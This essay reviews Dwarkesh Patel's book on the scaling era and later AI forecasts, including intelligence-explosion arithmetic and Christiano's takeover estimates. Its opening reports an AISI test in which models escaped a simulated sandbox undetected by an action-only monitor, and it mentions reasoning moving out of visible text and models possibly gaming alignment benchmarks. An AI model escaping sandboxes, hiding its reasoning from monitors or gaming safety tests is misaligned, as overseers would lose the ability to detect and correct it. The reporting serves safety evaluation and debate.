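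A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The earlier models tested had managed only six-minute problems. In another experiment it describes, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about one in six runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

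The models were following instructions, and AISI had switched off the safeguards, so the experiment measures what they can do but provides little evidence of how often they would try. It is still relevant to Shulman's scenario, in which people have time only while monitors catch the first digital moves. It also makes Amodei's X-ray more urgent, because developers need some way to read the network as reasoning moves out of the text and into the network. AISI judges that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

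Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from its models is low because they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout without Anthropic having noticed, and safeguards would probably catch much of the rest. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, not that alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though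 METR says the company changed none of the review's conclusions.

If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, their record is little evidence of how stronger ones will behave, as Yudkowsky warns in his fifth step. It doesn't follow that stronger models will be hostile. Ajeya Cotra, another of the book's interviewees, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that there are no settled methods for testing whether AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them.

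### The intelligence explosion as a loop

If humans keep doing AI research, developers may have years to improve these methods. Shulman told Patel in June 2023 that they might not have that long if AI systems do research that makes AI more efficient. The same chips could then run more AI researchers, or better ones, which would do more research.

Whether this accelerates depends on how much each round returns. Let r be the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, and suppose a first improvement doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run. If r is 2, that doubling leads to two more, those lead to four, then eight, and progress explodes. If r is 0.7, the further gains are 0.7 of a doubling, then 0.49, then 0.34, and the total comes to

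1 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 doublings,

or about a tenfold improvement, after which the loop adds nothing. The dividing line is r = 1. This leaves out how long each round takes, which determines whether an explosion lasts months or decades.

Shulman's evidence came partly from computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, estimated that research effort on chips had risen 18-fold since 1971, or slightly more than four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. Ideas did get harder to find, but each doubling of effort still brought nearly five doublings of the transistor count. For machine learning, Christiano said one could make a case that each doubling of research had improved efficiency about fourfold, which would make r equal to 2.

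He nevertheless told Patel that he was only "50 50" on whether better software alone could produce an explosion. Researchers made those past gains while their hardware kept growing, and each increase in scale made new easy improvements available. On a fixed stock of chips, the easy improvements would run out faster. He also expected a period in which AI and people each did what the other could not, which would make the take-off less abrupt. He gave a fast scenario a 20 or 30% chance and guessed that Shulman would give it about 60%.

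### Cowen's reply

In an interview published in January 2025, Cowen told Patel that AI might add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth. He did not doubt the models' intelligence. He argued that as AI makes some activities cheap, they shrink as a share of the economy, and growth increasingly depends on activities that are hard to improve, such as much of government, health care and education.

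The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose AI speeds up 90% of a process s-fold and cannot speed up the other 10%. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s).

If AI speeds up the 90% tenfold, the whole becomes only 5.3 times as fast. A hundredfold speedup makes the whole 9.2 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI can't make it more than 10 times as fast.

This is a strong reply to anyone who infers explosive growth directly from intelligence, but a weaker one to Shulman. AI may learn to do part of the slow 10%, and even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade's work into a year. In AI research, the slow part is mostly waiting for experiments on scarce chips, not for hospitals or schools. Cowen could be right about the economy and Shulman about the laboratories, where people might lose control of AI.

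OpenAI's figures allow a partial test. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If such tasks made up all of research, and the remaining 54% took people as long as before, research would go at most 1.85 times as fast. For now, the bottleneck that Cowen described exists inside OpenAI too, but it is easing quickly. r can't be calculated from these figures, because they measure how much work AI does, not how much that work improves the next AI.

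METR had much fuller access when it reviewed this risk at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Patel has moved towards Shulman's view. In mid-2025 he thought AGI might well take until the 2030s, but by November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030. One reader who uses AI at work all day objected that "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) granted that the models' weak ability to learn still limits them at work. Forecasters remain divided, though less than in 2023. In a discussion Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance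 of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

### Christiano in 2023 and 2026

Christiano's change of mind is the best documented of any guest's. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that developers would make it safe. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and he returned to Patel's podcast a week later.

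| Occasion | Event | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast, October 2023 | AI that can build a Dyson sphere | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
| Hinton Lectures, November 2026 | AI takeover within three years | "High risk"; "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible |
| Podcast, November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Podcast, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" |

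The 2023 percentages and the statement about takeover concern different events, so they don't show that Christiano went from 15% to even odds. A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure around the sun, and Christiano took the phrase to mean an industry with about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. His estimate was about what AI could build, regardless of whom it worked for. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots," as Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless*, and nobody can stop them. This could happen long before anyone builds anything in space, and it need not happen at all if the systems are aligned.

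Two other comparisons are fairer. In an April 2023 blog post, *My views on "doom"*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline. He now puts the chance of a takeover in a single year at about half that. His estimate for superintelligence can also be compared with his old one for the Dyson sphere, because he said in 2023 that the sphere would follow within a couple of years of AI that could do human jobs. If that still holds, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by late 2027 implies roughly a one-in-three chance of the sphere by about 2030, twice his old figure. He had described the old figures as made up and months out of date, so the doubling is only a rough guide.

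AI results in mathematics in 2026 were one reason for the change. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano cited hundreds of results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. In the passages quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his main short-term worry is that AI development is automating itself, which he had considered a toss-up in 2023. He had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but said that he spoke as a private citizen.

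He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. Otherwise a rival could steal the methods and overtake any company that slowed down for safety. He admitted that few people share this view. He also told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky rejected that plan in 2023, arguing that nobody would be able to check the answer.

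## How reviewers judged the book

Most reviewers liked the book, including some who found its view of AI one-sided. In a November 2025 Goodreads note, Gavin Leech listed the reviews and replied to the critical ones, sometimes impolitely. He quotes the New Yorker's praise for Patel's "detailed questions that no one else even knows to ask". About three-quarters of the 303 readers who had rated the book on the same page gave it four or five stars, though many of them probably already knew the podcast.

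Matthew Hutson reviewed the book in the Wall Street Journal in September 2025, together with *These Strange New Minds* by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield. Arena published its review around the time the hardcover came out. The most thorough review is Sophia Brown-Heidenreich's essay in American Affairs, which the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, also posted as commentary on 20 February 2026.

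### Who the book is for

Hutson found the layout staccato and could not tell which readers the authors had in mind. Excerpts begin without introducing the speaker, so readers have to turn to the biographies at the back to learn who is talking. Brown-Heidenreich finds the book denser than many of the original interviews, because Patel kept the hardest passages and cut most of what lay between them. He also left in many of the speakers' run-on and interrupted sentences.

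The AI Policy Bulletin went further, writing in a review quoted by Leech that the book "doesn't define terms or pause for context". Leech replied that the book has 140 definitions, that the same reviewer had praised its glossary, and that other reviewers had attacked him for defining words as ordinary as "learning". He is plainly right that the book defines its terms. saahityaedams (2025), in *The Scaling Era Book Review*, estimated that the references and glossary made up about half the book.

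That doesn't answer Hutson's objection, though. A margin note can define a residual stream as the running set of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, but the reader still has to follow two researchers who have used the term for years. One Goodreads reader from outside the technology industry learned a huge amount and found the book easy. Another, writing in Hebrew, got frustrated switching between the notes and the text, and gave up on the most technical parts. The book probably works best for people who already know roughly what a language model is and want to hear specialists argue.

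### Dates without a shared definition

Arena opens its review with the footnote about differing definitions of AGI and calls it one of the most revealing sentences in the book. Brown-Heidenreich objects separately that a single year sounds more precise than anyone's knowledge. She also gives the reply she would expect in San Francisco, that the year is only the mean of a probability distribution.

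This helps with precision but not with the differing definitions, because a distribution of dates still depends on how the event is defined. A mean can also mislead by itself. Someone who thinks AGI will arrive in either five years or 45, with even odds, would report a mean of 25 years, even though they don't expect it to arrive then.

Brown-Heidenreich concludes from the numbers only that the interviewees measure the time to AGI in years, not generations. The footnote does little to weaken this, since even Aschenbrenner, with his demanding definition of a remote worker, gave a date a few years away. The conclusion is less secure for the group as a whole, because some guests declined to answer, and people who think AGI is distant or badly defined have more reason to decline.

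### Who is missing

The publisher advertises the book as "the first comprehensive and contemporary portrait" of the technology, and Arena credits Patel with giving readers "the full spectrum of opinion". Brown-Heidenreich disagrees. She regrets the absence of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who considers large language models a dead end, and Gary Marcus, who is known for arguing that scaling will hit fundamental limits. Most of the dissent in the book comes from François Chollet. Ajeya Cotra is the only woman among about twenty interviewees.

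A Goodreads reader was surprised at how often Open Philanthropy came up compared with research scientists. Cotra and Carl Shulman both had ties to this funder, which has paid for a large share of the research on AI risk. The selection of interviewees therefore favours people who build large models and people who have long worried about them. The two groups disagree about much, but both expect the models to matter enormously.

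Brown-Heidenreich writes, "This is a community talking to itself," but she thinks there is great value in overhearing it. She describes researchers at rival companies who took the same degrees, worked for the same employers and went to the same house parties. All seven founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI.

Patel has since filled part of the gap by interviewing Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson". Brown-Heidenreich doubts that either man is a sceptic, because they dispute only whether AI will bring a singularity within years or merely a trillion-dollar industry. Even so, the book would have benefited from Sutton's objection. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn by imitating people, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake these models. The hardcover includes his argument for general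 methods but not his doubts about whether language models are a good example of such methods.

The same Spring 2026 issue of *American Affairs* carried a much harsher essay, *Understanding the LLM Bubble*. It argues that the investment boom cannot last if there is no path to superintelligence by 2028 and little prospect of dramatically better products. Patel's book does discuss a possible bubble, according to one Goodreads reader. One passage contrasts the indebted start-ups of the dot-com boom with today's buyers of AI chips, which are among the most profitable companies in history. Another raises the possibility that a disappointing new model could end the boom. The book therefore presents the case for a bubble but probably doesn't include anyone who believes there is one.

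### Whether disagreement counts against hype

Brown-Heidenreich defends the interviewees by pointing to their disagreements. Some expect AGI within five years and others in decades, and some trust current safety methods while others don't. If their claims were merely hype, she argues, one would expect more agreement.

The trouble is that people who disagree can share a bias. Write each guest's estimate as

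estimate = true date + b + e,

where b is an error that all the guests share and e is the guest's own error. Subtracting one guest's estimate from another's removes both the true date and b. The spread of the book's dates, from 2025 to 2040, therefore depends only on the individual errors (and on the differing definitions). If every guest were twenty years too early, the spread would be just as wide.

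The interviewees' disagreements are evidence against a coordinated sales pitch, which may be all Brown-Heidenreich means by "merely hype". But critics usually complain about the interviewees' stake in language models. Sebastian Gebski, a Goodreads reviewer, wrote that nearly all of them were strongly invested in the technology and that much of what they said was subtle marketing. Another reader noticed that many guests were confident in views that contradict one another. For at least some of them, that confidence fits poorly with Brown-Heidenreich's picture of people grappling honestly with the unknown.

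Statements against a speaker's own interest are better evidence. Amodei, for example, admitted that he had very little idea what alignment training changes inside his models, which does not help sell them. Warnings of catastrophe are harder to interpret, because saying that a technology might end the world can also make it sound worth investing in. The best evidence is how predictions turned out, and so far it does not suggest that the speakers shared a large bias toward hype. Amodei's 2023 forecast about conversation came true, and Chollet's doubts about how models would do on his own test proved wrong within six months.

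Some guests have also bet money on their forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner runs a $1.5 billion hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025). Several of his former colleagues at OpenAI see him as a lucky novice who has repackaged hype as a pitch to investors. Sholto Douglas, a friend who was also interviewed for the book, defends him. Patrick Collison, whose company published the book, was among the fund's first backers. The fund gives Aschenbrenner a motive to talk up AI, but it also loses money if his forecasts are wrong.

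### Patel's independence

Brown-Heidenreich writes that Patel has never worked for an AI lab, "freeing him from financial conflicts of interest". But a salary is only one kind of financial tie, and the New York Times's 2026 profile reports professional and financial ties between Patel and some of his guests. The newsletter The Profile, summarising that article, calls him "an embedded operator who documents power from inside the room".

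One such tie was public before the hardcover came out. In April 2025 Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI agents, named Patel, Collison and Douglas among its investors. Patel interviewed two of its founders the same month.

Patel also advertises for companies in the AI industry. The sponsors of Gwern Branwen's episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast included Turing, which sells training and evaluation services to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In September 2026, after Brown-Heidenreich's essay, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) carried an advertisement for Grok Bot, an assistant from the AI company xAI, and Patel added that his team uses it as a producer.

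None of this shows that money influenced Patel's questions or editing. In 2025 he was more cautious about timelines than many of his guests, and he pressed Amodei hard in 2026. His need for access to guests is a more likely influence. Brown-Heidenreich observes that he rarely raises controversial subjects, even with founders who are in the news for them, and she thinks this is why they trust him enough to think aloud. This restraint also makes it easier for companies to avoid unwelcome questions. That matters little when Jared Kaplan is explaining why loss curves are smooth, but more in the chapters on safety and impact, where the speakers' companies have something to lose.

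### Little about policy

Brown-Heidenreich also finds that the book offers little to policymakers. It does not discuss export controls on chips or whether federal law should override state AI laws. She blames Patel less than his surroundings in San Francisco, where she thinks engineers look for technical solutions and have few plans for what to do if those fall short. Patel has argued elsewhere for export controls and for protecting model weights, the parameters that a thief could copy and run. Aschenbrenner has sketched a government-backed AI project with security like that of the Manhattan Project. She objects that these ideas remain scattered across interviews and blog posts.

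Arena thought Patel's best questions were about geopolitics, and pointed to two of the late chapters. The two reviews are compatible, since the book has a good deal on what states might do to each other with AI and very little on what a legislature should do about it. A policy framework would have forced Patel and Leech to choose between their guests' views, which they mostly refuse to do. Arena found that refusal sometimes frustrating but honest.

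The guests' disagreements bear on policy. Brown-Heidenreich describes a set of "no regrets" measures, such as more energy supply, outside evaluation of models and better cybersecurity, which make sense whether or not AI transforms the world. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has speculated that these may be far too mild if AGI is only a few years away. A reader who accepts Aschenbrenner's dates has much more reason to agree with Clark than one who accepts Tyler Cowen's estimate of half a percentage point of extra growth.

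### The cutoff

Arena considers the November 2024 cutoff a weakness in a book that aims to be comprehensive, but not in a snapshot of what people thought at the time. In his Goodreads note, Leech agreed that printing a paper book about AI was not sane while the field changed daily, but he thought relying on Twitter or Claude to learn about it was no saner. He described calling the book an oral history as his "protective amulet", but that label is a better defense for the interviews than for the introductions and definitions, which he and Patel wrote themselves.

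The book's unluckiest omission is the concession that Chollet, its main dissenter, made after o3 succeeded on his test. The book's coverage ends one month before that success.

The reviews have dated too. Arena puts the largest models at the time at around 10^25 FLOP and concludes that training compute would have to grow 100,000-fold to reach the scale Kaplan expects AGI to need. By Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, the remaining factor was already only 200 to 2,000. One Goodreads reader in December 2025 enjoyed the book partly because of its age, since several of its forecasts about tests and data centres could by then be checked.

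### Two arguments about numbers

Hutson objected that Patel and Summerfield both describe "our mushy brains" in bits and operations per second, measures he says don't apply to brains. Leech replied sarcastically that he had just learned that computational neuroscience was a fake field, or that the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle was false. The principle is that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. It does not specify how many operations the simulation would need, and a comparison with AI training depends on that number.

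Patel's figure of 10^24 FLOP for a brain between birth and age 18 shows the difficulty. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, so the figure implies nearly 2 × 10^15 operations a second. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the signalling between neurons to estimate a rate of 10^13 to 10^17. Over 18 years, that comes to between about 6 × 10^21 and 6 × 10^25 operations. GPT-4's training run, at roughly 2 × 10^25, is near the top of this range. Hutson goes too far in ruling out the units altogether, but giving a single figure makes the comparison look much firmer than it is.

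The other argument is about the book's claim that language models "now complete 50 percent of code characters" at Google. Mindaugas Mozūras, a reader on Goodreads, called this a misrepresentation, because Google also said, in its own sentence about the figure, that engineers accept 37% of the suggestions. Leech took him to mean that the models wrote only 37% of the 50%, or about 18% of the code. Mozūras had only set the two quotations side by side, without multiplying the figures.

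Google's post, *AI in software engineering at Google* (June 2024), defines the measure as

accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + characters typed by hand).

The model's share of the code already excludes rejected suggestions. If a model offers an engineer 100 completions of 30 characters each and the engineer accepts 37, the model contributes 1,110 characters. If the engineer types another 1,110 by hand, the model's share is 50%. Multiplying that share by the 37% acceptance rate would deduct the rejected suggestions a second time.

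Leech is therefore right about the 50%. But the book slightly overstates what Google measured, because Google excluded pasted text. The models supplied half of the characters that engineers typed or accepted, which is less than half of all new code if engineers pasted any of it.
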